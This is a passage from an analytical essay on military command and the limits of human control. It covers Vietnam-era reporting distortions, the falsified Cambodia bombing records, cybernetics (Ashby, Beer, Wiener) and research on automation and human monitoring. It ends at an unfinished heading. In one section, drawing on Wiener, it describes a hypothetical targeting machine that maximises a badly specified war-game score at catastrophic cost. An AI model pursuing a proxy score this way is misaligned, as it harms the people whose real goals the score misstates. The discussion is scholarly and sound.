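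Advisers also had trouble finding out the facts. An adviser might have to grade about fifty hamlets, many of which he could not visit in a given month, and he usually spoke little Vietnamese. He relied on the Vietnamese district chief, who wanted to look successful, and he was grading work he was there to help with. An essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* recreates a morning briefing at MACV at which an officer announces that 223 more hamlets have become relatively secure. A navy planner in the audience had asked his colleagues what "relatively secure" meant, and they agreed it meant that the enemy was not coming over the wire every night. The essay is a literary memoir, not a transcript, but the vagueness it describes was real.

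The hamlet grading system had more checks than the body count. Inspectors visited hamlets and compared what they found with the grades. The Simulmatics Corporation, a contractor, studied the system in 1968 and judged it sound enough for following broad trends, but less so for assessing a particular hamlet. From 1970 a revised version asked advisers for facts, such as whether armed guerrillas had entered the hamlet that month. A computer turned the answers into grades using a formula the advisers did not see, which made the grades harder to inflate.

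The grades also fell when things got worse, so the system did reflect conditions in the countryside to some extent. The share of the population rated relatively secure dropped from about 67% at the end of 1967 to about 60% after the communists' Tet Offensive early the next year. By the early 1970s the share was above 90%, and much of this improvement was probably genuine, because the guerrillas had suffered heavy losses during Tet. But the state of the hamlets had become a poor guide to whether South Vietnam would survive, because the army that captured Saigon in 1975 came from North Vietnam with tanks and artillery.

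### Van Creveld and the demand for information

In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld blames the command system as a whole more than any one number. He argues that armies are always searching for certainty, and that this search became self-defeating in Vietnam. American forces there had one radio for every 4.5 soldiers, compared with one for every 38.6 in the Second World War. They also had computers and satellite links, and their commanders circled above the troops in helicopters.

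He attributes the demand for all this to how the army was organised. It had divided its work among many specialised units, each with its own chain of command, so even a modest operation required several headquarters to exchange messages. Leaders also pooled helicopters and supplies and ran much of the air war from far away, so distant staffs needed details that a local commander would once have kept in his head. The signals network was the most elaborate any army had built, but it could not keep up with the demand, which General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, called a bottomless pit.

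Van Creveld describes an information pathology, in which a command system's demand for information damages the understanding that the information is meant to provide. An invented example shows how a staff can know less as it receives more. If 120 reports arrive each day and analysts can study only 100, after a month 600 are waiting and each new report waits six days to be studied. If the staff responds by asking the field for updates, the backlog grows faster. Meanwhile, a company commander who has to fill in another form has less time to check whether the last one was right. Pressure from the top for accurate figures therefore produced, in van Creveld's words, "inaccuracy and uncertainty".

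Between 1967 and 1972 the US Air Force spent nearly a billion dollars a year on Igloo White, a network of sensors that detected trucks on the supply trails through Laos and directed aircraft to bomb them. In 1970 the air force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than were believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Anyone who compared the two figures could catch that mistake, but an inflated count that was still plausible was much harder to catch.

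Daddis supports part of van Creveld's argument, since he also finds that officers collected far more information than anyone analysed. But centralisation and heavy reporting may not always ruin understanding. A highly centralised American command with even better communications did well in the Gulf War, where aircraft could photograph the enemy's tanks in the desert. Van Creveld's explanation seems to fit best when what a commander needs to know is hard to count.

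He also concedes that the Americans could hardly have followed the war without statistics, which is the best defence of the people who did the counting. There was no front, and thousands of small incidents were scattered across the country. A general who refused all numbers would have had to rely on anecdotes and on visits to very few places. Older measures, such as captured ground, did not always do better. In September 1918 American officers in France congratulated themselves on capturing the St. Mihiel salient, although their prisoners' statements suggested that the Germans had already begun to leave.

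Analysts sometimes used numbers to correct the generals. Enthoven's staff used records of firefights to show why attrition was failing. Their method worked because they asked a question they could answer from the records and had no stake in whether the answer was encouraging. Abrams thought success should be measured by population security, but Daddis finds that he never revised MACV's measures to match.

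### The false records of the bombing of Cambodia

In the cases described so far, it is possible that nobody had the true figures. But in the bombing of Cambodia, a small group had them and arranged for everyone else to receive false ones.

From March 1969 to May 1970, B-52 bombers flew more than 3,800 sorties against North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. Planners chose a cover target in South Vietnam for each mission and had the crews briefed on it. As the aircraft approached, a ground radar station directed them over the border to the real target. Only the pilots and navigators knew to expect this. Major Hal Knight, who supervised a crew at one such station, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973 that a courier brought him the real coordinates, and that after the mission he burned the papers and reported a strike on the cover target.

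His reports entered the Pentagon's ordinary record of air operations along with thousands of honest ones. True accounts went separately to those with permission to see them. President Richard Nixon knew, as did his national security adviser Henry Kissinger, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. So did Abrams and the officers who planned the raids. A few senior members of Congress had been told privately. The rest of Congress and the public were misled, and so was Robert Seamans, the civilian head of the air force whose planes were dropping the bombs.

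Nixon had the true records of the bombing, so the false ones did not make him lose touch with it. He kept formal control and a fair idea of where the bombs were going. Seamans and Congress lost the ability to question the campaign because it did not appear in their documents.

The false data stayed in the records after they had served their purpose, and in 1973 the Pentagon sent the Senate committee classified tables that showed no B-52 strikes in Cambodia before May 1970. The staff who compiled the tables may well have believed them, since they matched the official record. Adding up the entries more carefully would not have exposed the deception. Somebody had to compare them with a source outside the system, and in the end that source was Knight. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later used the affair to argue that computers help officials escape responsibility.

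### Arendt and the Pentagon Papers

The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought the deepest failure over Vietnam was that the intelligence services' gloomy and mostly accurate reports had almost no effect on what the government did. Her essay "Lying in Politics" appeared in November 1971, a few months after newspapers began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy that McNamara had commissioned.

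Arendt gives two reasons. Some officials thought like public relations men. Their aim in the war had gradually become to make the world believe in American power, and they could work on that image without regard to what was happening in Vietnam. Others were what she calls problem-solvers, clever men from universities and research institutes who reduced the war to a set of options with probabilities. They calculated where they should have used judgment, and she thinks they came to trust their theories more than the facts that contradicted them. In her view, these officials deceived themselves before they deceived anyone else, and eventually lost all contact with the facts.

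If she is right, better reporting would not have helped. But the same documents support a more ordinary explanation, that leaders understood the bad news and went on for political reasons. In March 1965 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, assigned percentages to American aims in Vietnam, giving 70% to avoiding a humiliating defeat and 10% to a better life for the South Vietnamese. Johnson also questioned favourable reports. When Westmoreland reported in April 1967 that attrition was working, Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add divisions too, and where it would all end. *On Strategy* (Summers, 1982) reports that Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon history, and Richard Betts later concluded that the policy-making system did everything it was designed to do.

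Johnson's decisions depended at least partly on events. He sent large ground forces in 1965 because South Vietnam seemed about to collapse, and he almost certainly would not have sent them if the country had been doing well, though his main aim may have been to avoid losing. Arendt's account better fits the claim that the war was on course to be won, which officials kept making regardless of what was in the reports.

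Her account and the political one also apply to different people, because some leaders kept bad news from others. In *The Generals*, the journalist Thomas Ricks describes how Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, an adviser who was very pessimistic about the war, arranged to brief the Joint Chiefs in 1963. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, helped cancel the briefing shortly before it began. That October the State Department produced a report on unfavourable trends in the war statistics, and McNamara asked Rusk to make sure that the department issued no more military appraisals without the Joint Chiefs' approval. McNamara had evidently understood the report, but people who might have learned from the next one had less chance to see it. Early in his command, Westmoreland told advisers to "accentuate the positive". *Knowledge Was Power in Vietnam* (Lee, 2010) argues that official channels let good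 news reach the president and filtered out the bad. This is true of much of the reporting, but it makes senior leaders sound more innocent than they were.

Good numbers could be useful to a president who did not believe them. *About Face* (Hackworth, 1989), a memoir by an army colonel who turned against the Vietnam War, describes how the Nixon administration eagerly sought favourable reports on the South Vietnamese army as a "smokescreen". On this account, the reports had to make a decision look reasonable but no longer had to inform one.

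The order of events is also a reason not to blame the numbers for everything. On 18 December 1965, before most of the large American operations and the counts they produced, Johnson asked McNamara whether it was true that no military action could guarantee victory. McNamara said it was, and that they had been too optimistic. Distorted figures help explain why officers in Saigon kept believing in attrition, but they do much less to explain why Johnson and McNamara, who had already heard the doubt stated plainly, sent more troops the following year.

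## Filtering, speed and opacity: three limits on control

Body counts in Vietnam misled generals partly because officers had reasons to inflate them. But a commander might lose control even if everyone reported honestly. Writers on early computing and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) gave three reasons. He may face more events than he can take in or respond to, a machine may act before he can work out what it is doing, or he may depend on a system that nobody can explain to him.

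### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, set out his law in a 1956 textbook. It concerns variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. A traffic light that shows red, amber or green has a variety of three. Ashby imagined a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator, which is anything meant to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. The disturbance comes first, the regulator responds, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response.

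Suppose an enemy may attack with one to twelve battalions. The defending commander learns the number in time to respond, and he can send zero, four or eight reserve battalions. The outcome is the number of attacking battalions that his reserve doesn't match.

| Attacking battalions | Reserve he sends | Battalions left unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
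| 9, 10, 11 or 12 | 8 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

He has reduced twelve possible outcomes to four, the fewest possible. Only three combinations, for example, leave two battalions unmatched: two attackers against no reserve, six against four, and ten against eight. Each outcome can result from at most three of the twelve attacks, so there must be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes.

Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

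variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In bits, log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 3.585 − 1.585 = 2, and two bits distinguish four outcomes.

This form of the law assumes that, for any one response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Barbed wire might make that assumption false. If two attacking battalions did no more harm than one, four no more than three, and so on, each outcome could cover six attacks, and two outcomes would be enough. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction to Ashby's idea, calls such an effect buffering and subtracts a further term for it, which is one bit here.

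The commander must also know which attack he faces. Ashby gave a second version of the law for this, in which H stands for average uncertainty in bits:

H(outcome) ≥ H(attack) − [H(response) − H(response, once the attack is known)]

Suppose that all twelve attacks are equally likely and that he uses each size of reserve equally often. If he always matches the reserve to the attack, anyone who knows the attack knows his response, so the bracket is 1.585 − 0 and the minimum is 2 bits, as before. If he picks the reserve at random, the bracket is 1.585 − 1.585 = 0, and his three options gain him nothing. Options help a commander only to the extent that his choice among them depends on the situation. The commander in the earlier example gained nothing from his options because he approved nine-tenths of the real targets and nine-tenths of the mistaken ones.

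A commander left with four possible outcomes can still be in control, because Ashby required only that a regulator keep the outcome within an acceptable range. A heated water-bath, for example, might stay anywhere between 36 and 37°C. If the troops already in the line can hold off four battalions without help, this commander has enough control.

Ashby's law is a theorem about tables, so no invention can overturn it. But to apply it to a war, someone has to fill in the table, and nobody can list every disturbance in a real campaign. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, objects that applying the law to human institutions is "more art than science", which seems fair. The law can show what a commander would need to keep control, but it can't be used to measure how much control he has.

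### Attenuators and amplifiers

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to companies and governments. A manager always faces more variety than he can match alone. He can reduce the variety that reaches him with what Beer called an attenuator, or increase the variety of his own response with an amplifier. The hamlet grades in Vietnam were attenuators, since they reduced eighteen scores to one letter. Mission command is an amplifier, because the commander states one purpose and each subordinate chooses a response that suits his own situation.

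Beer tried out these ideas in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government hired him in 1971 to help run the industries it had nationalised. Under the plan, factories would send a few figures to Santiago every day by telex, and a computer would look for unusual changes. When it found one, it would alert the factory's manager, and his superiors would hear about the problem only if he failed to fix it within a set time. By design, ministers would not see most of the data. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete, so it never had a proper test.

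In a radio lecture that year, quoted in shiftN's *Systems Library*, Beer complained that an occasional vote is "not a big enough variety amplifier". A voter may have detailed views on schools, taxes and defence, but can express very little of them on a ballot paper. A commander who can only approve or reject is in much the same position. He can reject a plan to bomb a bridge, but the planners can't tell from this that he wants the bridge left standing until his reserve has crossed. He gains variety if he can also amend the plan, question the people who made it, or change the rules for the next one.

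An attenuator does no harm if the situations it lumps together require the same response. The commander facing twelve possible attacks needs to know only whether the enemy is sending one to four battalions, five to eight, or nine to twelve. The range gives him 1.585 bits of information instead of the 3.585 in the exact number, but the missing detail would not change his response. The hamlet grades did not meet this condition, because hamlets graded C could differ in how urgently they needed soldiers.

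### The pinhole calculation

The March 2026 white paper on NATO's Lessons Learned Portal compares a commander's view of a battle to a pinhole. In its example, sensors collect 6 terabytes of data in a day, and the commander sees 100 targets with 4 megabytes of data for each. He therefore sees 400 megabytes out of 6 million, or about 0.007%. That small share doesn't by itself show that he has lost control.

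One problem is that bytes don't measure variety in Ashby's sense. An hour of drone video over an empty field may fill several gigabytes, yet a commander may learn from it only that the field is empty. A two-word message that the enemy has crossed the river takes up almost no space but may change his whole plan. If every camera doubled its resolution in both directions, the daily total might rise to 24 terabytes and the share of it that reaches him would shrink to 0.0017%, but he would understand the battle as well as before.

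Most of the data have no bearing on a commander's choice. At a plausible rate for high-definition video of 3.6 gigabytes an hour, 6 terabytes is nearly 1,700 hours of footage, or about seventy days of continuous viewing. No commander of a large force has ever seen more than a tiny part of what his soldiers and scouts could see between them. If seeing so small a part proved a loss of control, then Schwarzkopf and Napoleon had lost control too.

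Subordinates also absorb variety. A battalion deals with a sniper, a supply officer finds another road, and the general hears about neither. Ashby compared good regulation to air-conditioning, which isn't doing its job if someone in a closed room can tell that it's getting hotter outside. Similarly, a general may hear nothing about a stretch of river because a capable colonel has it under control. But he may also hear nothing because the colonel's radio has failed or the colonel is afraid to call, and he can't tell which from the silence alone.

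This reply may be weaker now that armies need fewer people to choose targets. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET. The system helps staff sort information and plan strikes, and it may do the sorting better than the 2,000 did. But a general could ask an officer why he had left something out, and some of those officers would have mentioned an oddity without being asked.

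INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, also describes how a decision loop may become "self-referential" and spread its own errors. For example, one program might label a house as a command post, and a second might count that label as evidence. The commander would then see two sources for the target, although the second only repeats the first. Staffs can guard against this by tracing each source back to the original human or sensor observation, but only if the software keeps a record of it.

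Filtering is still a reasonable worry, but the percentage doesn't support it. The danger depends on whether the filter's designer knew which differences would change the commander's decision.

### What NASA found about lost information

The white paper also cites a NASA report to support a claim that ties a figure of 70% to high workload. The report, *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (Billings and Cheaney, 1981), does give a figure of over 70%, but as a share of all the incident reports analysed, whatever the workload at the time. Analysts read 12,373 reports that pilots and air traffic controllers had voluntarily sent to NASA, and judged that 9,046 of them, or about 73%, involved a problem in passing information from one person to another.

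Billings and Cheaney think workload contributes to these problems. They list it fifth among six features of the system that they found alongside them, and they separately list human failings such as distraction and forgetting. One chapter examines 52 incidents in which a controller briefed his replacement badly or not at all. It counts workload as a factor in two of them and failure to recall information in fourteen. But heavy traffic was the most frequent explanation in the five cases where the controller gave no briefing.

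In the chapter on emergencies, 52 of the 168 cases (31%) involved a problem with passing information, well below the 73% for incident reports in general. This is weak evidence that people communicate better under pressure, because a pilot whose engine fails will report it however well everyone communicated, while many of the other reports probably exist only because a message went astray.

The NASA findings are more useful as evidence about filtering, because the information nearly always existed. In 37% of the recorded problems nobody sent the message, in another 37% the message was inaccurate, incomplete or unclear, and equipment failed in only 3%. One of the most common findings was that the person who had the information didn't think it necessary to pass it on. A staff officer who leaves a fact out of a summary makes the same judgement, as does an engineer who leaves a field off a screen.

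### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

Better filters wouldn't help a commander who gets the right information too late to use it. Wiener (1960), in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, notes that machines do some tasks much faster than people. He accepts that we can perhaps eventually understand any machine we build, but we may not understand it until it has finished its task, which is too late to prevent a disaster. People can therefore keep the right to criticise a machine even though "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

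Wiener thought that machines able to learn made this worse. An IBM checkers program compared past games to determine how much weight to give factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. He had chosen the factors it could take into account, but he no longer knew why it chose one move over another. Wiener concluded that designers and operators lose sight of many of the steps such a machine takes to reach a result, just when they need to know whether to interfere.

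In Wiener's comparison with ataxia, the patient has sound muscles but falls because he can't feel that he is leaning. Similarly, a stop button lets a commander turn a machine off but doesn't supply the missing feedback, so the commander may not know when to use it until it is too late.

Wiener also describes a bottle factory that someone has programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Bottles are not especially fast, so the trouble can't be speed alone. It depends on how much happens before a correction takes effect:

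actions before correction = actions per hour × hours to notice, understand and respond

Recent air campaigns make the first number large. Operation Epic Fury, an American campaign in 2026, reportedly carried out nearly 900 strikes in its first twelve hours, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a British defence institute. That is 75 an hour, or one every 48 seconds. Suppose that the first reliable damage reports took four hours to arrive. About 300 strikes would have gone ahead before anyone could learn from the first. (In a nuclear alert, the whole sum has to fit into minutes.)

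Although the strikes came 48 seconds apart, analysts may have studied some of the targets for years, since RUSI attributes the tempo to data that people had gathered over decades. But they may have lacked time to check that nothing had changed. A building that an analyst correctly identified as a barracks in 2019 could have become a clinic since.

The number of targets may well rise. Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* gives American commanders' estimate for a large war, and a European general told RUSI's researchers that he would like to identify 3,000 a day. One person working around the clock to review 3,000 targets a day would have about 29 seconds for each. Thirty officers who each reviewed 100 over a twelve-hour shift would have about seven minutes per target. An army can therefore allow more time for each target by assigning more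 reviewers, but part of the software's appeal is that it lets the army do without them.

### Machines trained on war games

Wiener expected that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch missiles. Programmers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to be much use. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival.

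A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose a side gains ten points for each enemy missile base it destroys and loses one point for each of its own cities destroyed. Destroying twenty bases and losing fifteen cities scores 185, while holding fire and losing nothing scores zero. A machine that picks the higher-scoring plan is working as designed, and a faster or more accurate one would pick the same plan. The fault is in the scoring, as it was when units in Vietnam pursued the body count at the expense of the war.

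Wiener points out that human officers learn from war games too. A colonel who had won many of them might also pick up bad habits. But he would presumably recognize that losing fifteen cities is a huge loss, because he knows things about cities that are not in the game's rules.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a reply in *Science* later in 1960. He denied that a machine could have a will of its own, and argued that any intentions it seemed to have were those of the people who had programmed it or given it rules for working out further intentions. This is a good answer to fears of a rebellious machine, but it does little against the war-game example, which requires only that people fail to write down what they want. Samuel's point may even make that problem plainer, since a machine that follows its rules exactly will also follow the bad ones.

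### Setting limits in advance

A person doesn't have to keep pace with a machine to control it. A fuse cuts off current faster than anyone could reach the switch, and nobody thinks householders have lost control of their wiring. An electrician understood the danger beforehand and chose a fuse that would respond to it.

Some military planners want to control fast systems by setting limits in advance. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and limits into the system itself, where they would apply continuously, instead of relying on people to intervene occasionally. NATO Allied Command Transformation plans to feed rules of engagement, commander's intent and legal thresholds into an automated targeting system, while keeping human judgment as "the ultimate authority". Moltke's directives had a similar purpose, since he too had to make decisions before events moved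 too fast for him to direct.

This answers Wiener's argument when people can foresee and precisely describe the situations that matter. Software can easily apply a rule that forbids strikes within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but the rule doesn't protect patients whose doctors have moved them to a school that isn't on the list. Moltke's officers could disobey the letter of an order to serve its purpose because they understood the purpose. An army would have to test whether software can do the same with a written statement of intent, preferably on cases that the people who wrote the rules had not thought of.

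Someone must also notice when the limits no longer suit the situation. That leaves the commander monitoring a process that usually runs without him, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued people do badly. He can make the monitoring easier by limiting how much the system may do before a person reviews it. If it had to stop for review after every 50 strikes, a wrong rule could affect no more than 50 before someone had a chance to catch it, though the enemy would benefit from each pause.

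### Weizenbaum and Rosenberg on systems nobody understands

More time would not help with a system that stayed obscure however long people studied it. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued in *Science* in 1972 that officials were coming to rely on such systems. An official who can't follow a computer's reasoning, and can't do the work without it, has to accept its output. If someone challenges the result, neither person can argue about it, because neither has a theory of how the computer reached it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" because no human being answers for the machine's output.

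Ronni Rosenberg, who wrote her master's thesis at MIT under Weizenbaum's supervision, made his idea more precise. She argues that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and what for. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

Like the clerk, a general doesn't need to know how a targeting program stores its data, but he does need to know what its rankings mean. Suppose he wants to know which buildings contain enemy soldiers, but the program ranks buildings by how closely they resemble ones that analysts previously marked as enemy positions. The two lists will often agree, but they will differ when the enemy changes his habits or when the analysts have been making the same mistake for months. A general who confuses the two won't know when to be suspicious. The engineer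 who built the program could explain every line of its code and still might never learn that the general had misunderstood it.

Rosenberg thinks that this gap between a system's real purpose and the one its users believe in often begins before anyone writes code, when people reshape a problem to suit a computer and leave out whatever they can't express in a program. Later programmers add to the system until it has no identifiable author. She doubts that technical remedies can close the gap, because even a program proven to meet its specification may solve the wrong problem. She counts the people who design, maintain and use a system as part of it, so on her account a well-written program could still leave an army with an incomprehensible system.

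Weizenbaum's claim about responsibility is too strong as a description of armed forces. A commander remains accountable for what his forces do even if a computer advised him. He is also responsible for deciding to rely on the computer, as are the people who tested and bought it. But he may lose the ability to explain why a particular building was on the target list, which makes it hard for an inquiry to tell an unlucky decision from a careless one. Weizenbaum is more convincing about how officials behave, because a system that nobody understands gives them an excuse. However, officials can also use a system that some people do understand as an excuse. Pentagon officials did so with the falsified Cambodia records, which a few officers had understood perfectly.

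### When it is reasonable to rely on what you cannot explain

People can reasonably rely on things they cannot explain, such as aspirin and aircraft. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because they had seen its effects in a great many patients.

Commanders have long depended on experts for judgments they could not make themselves. On 4 June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings, planned for the next day, because his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, forecast bad weather. That evening Stagg predicted a short improvement, and the landings went ahead on the 6th. Eisenhower could not have made either forecast, but he had heard Stagg's practice forecasts in the preceding weeks and compared them with the actual weather. Several teams of forecasters, who often disagreed, had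 argued over the charts before Stagg briefed him. Eisenhower also knew how wind and cloud would affect his ships and aircraft, so he understood the forecast well enough to make his decision.

Nor did responsibility evaporate. Eisenhower wrote a note, in case the landings failed, in which he took all the blame himself.

His reliance was reasonable because he had a record of success on the same kind of task, understood what the answer meant, and would soon have found out if the forecasts were poor. A commander can apply the same standards to a program. He doesn't need to follow its calculations, but someone must have compared its answers with the truth in similar conditions. He also needs to know what the program doesn't take into account and have a way to discover its mistakes that doesn't depend on the program itself. Without these, he has crossed the threshold Rosenberg describes between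 reliance and unjustified trust.

How good a program's test record must be depends on how often the commander will use the program and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a program has identified 300 targets in a trial without an error. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At 1,500 targets a day, that would mean fifteen mistakes daily. To lower the possible number to one or two a day, the testers would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and the enemy would have to keep behaving as it did during the trial.

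They would also have to know whether the answers were correct, which is harder in war than in weather forecasting. Eisenhower could look out of the window to see whether Stagg had been right. An air force that has bombed a house two hundred kilometres behind the front may never find out who was inside. If it counts every destroyed house as a success, its record will look excellent whether or not the program identified the right targets. The best evidence would come from places people can inspect. When an army captures ground it has bombed, it can send people to a random sample of the targets and compare what they find with the program's predictions.

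## How people lose track of a process they only monitor

Even if an army tests a targeting program until it is right nearly every time, somebody still has to notice when it goes wrong and take over. People who have only been supervising a machine are often bad at this. Researchers call this weakness the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and they first studied it in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits.

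### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) reports that managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this could make things worse. Designers automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge's paper brings together what psychologists and engineers had found in control rooms, and reports no experiment of her own.

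Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has to raise the temperature of a vessel makes a few adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, so the temperature swings above and below the target. After a year of only watching, the experienced operator may do the same, and he will find it hard to tell whether a fault in the plant or his own corrections are causing the swings. He will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

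An operator who only monitors a plant also forgets how it works, because people remember best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a worry that such plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire. Frequent breakdowns keep operators in practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most training.

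Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge writes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They used this time to draw conclusions rather than memorise readings, for example that a tank would be full by ten o'clock or that a sticking valve was best left alone. An operator who has to act at once, without this preparation, can use only the limited information in front of him.

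Attention also fades. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. They still caught more than seven in ten at the end of two hours, so Bainbridge goes too far in concluding that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible". But the double jumps came a dozen times in each half hour, whereas a serious fault in a good plant might come once in several years, and there is little reason to think that people would be as good at noticing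 it.

An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit tried to take off without setting the flaps. The warning system they relied on did not sound, and the crash killed all but one person on board. Managers can also have operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

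The machine may also hide the fault. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The crew noticed nothing until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

### Why she calls the monitor's task impossible

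If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person monitoring the computer cannot repeat the calculation in time to check the answer, so he can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But the engineers may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. If he disagrees with the computer, he has no good way to decide which of them is right, which is why Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

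Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that the question is whether a building holds enemy soldiers. The computer is right 98% of the time and the officer 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases,

computer right, officer wrong: 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98

officer right, computer wrong: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 18

In 1,000 decisions, the officer and the computer disagree 116 times, and the computer is right in 98 of those cases. If the officer overrules the computer whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 98% to his own 90%, and if he never overrules it, his presence has no effect on the decisions as they are made.

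But those 116 cases contain 18 of the computer's 20 mistakes. If the officer can set them aside for someone to examine properly, he can catch those 18 by rechecking about an eighth of the buildings. The task is impossible only if he has to rule at once, though he also needs information of his own, as the corps commander did. Bainbridge nearly says this herself. She has in mind a person checking in real time, and she ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

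### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Bainbridge mostly contrasts a person who controls a process with one who watches it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two MIT engineers, had already described the steps in between in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their scale, reworded here, is the usual starting point for discussing levels of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does instead of the person.

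| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most carries out a decision already made | The whole decision |
| 2 | Lists options | Choosing, from the list or outside it |
| 3 | Lists options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carrying it out or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
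| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice before carrying it out | Stopping it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if its program calls for a report | Reading what arrives |
| 10 | Also determines whether to do the job at all | Reading what arrives |

The corps commander who approves forty strikes a day from a screen is at level 5. If the strikes went ahead unless he objected, he would be at level 6, the highest level at which he can still stop a particular strike.

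The scale describes who chooses and who acts, but not where the information comes from. A general at level 5 might be looking at raw photographs or at a one-line summary written by software. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by giving a system separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Even this scheme can fail to fit real equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite an American aviation working group which found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels and then dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features in many combinations.

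### Endsley and Kiris: the failed navigator

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published the most cited experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. The task was to make navigation decisions for a car journey. Some participants decided alone, and the rest had an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system gave some of them recommendations and left the choice to them. For others, it chose an option and acted only if they agreed, or acted unless they vetoed it. At the highest level of automation, it made every decision without them. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

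The experimenters measured awareness by asking people questions about the situation. People who had worked with the system knew the basic facts about as well as those who had decided alone, but understood less of what the facts meant for the journey. Comprehension was best among those who had decided alone, lower at intermediate levels of automation, and worst under full automation. Decision times after the failure followed a similar pattern, and people took longest if the system had previously done everything for them.

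Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare the alternatives and work out what a closed road implies, while someone watching a program choose can see the same closed road without working out what it implies. Inattention is a less convincing explanation, because people who had stopped looking should also have done worse on the basic facts. Psychologists had found something similar with lists of words, which people remember better if they have to produce each word from a clue than if they read it.

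The result matters for command because it concerns comprehension, and a headquarters would not easily notice that loss. An officer who can recite the facts sounds well informed even without understanding them. But a delay in choosing a route for a car is a narrow measure, and an extra minute matters little to a general who has until tomorrow to decide.

### A game in which automation helped

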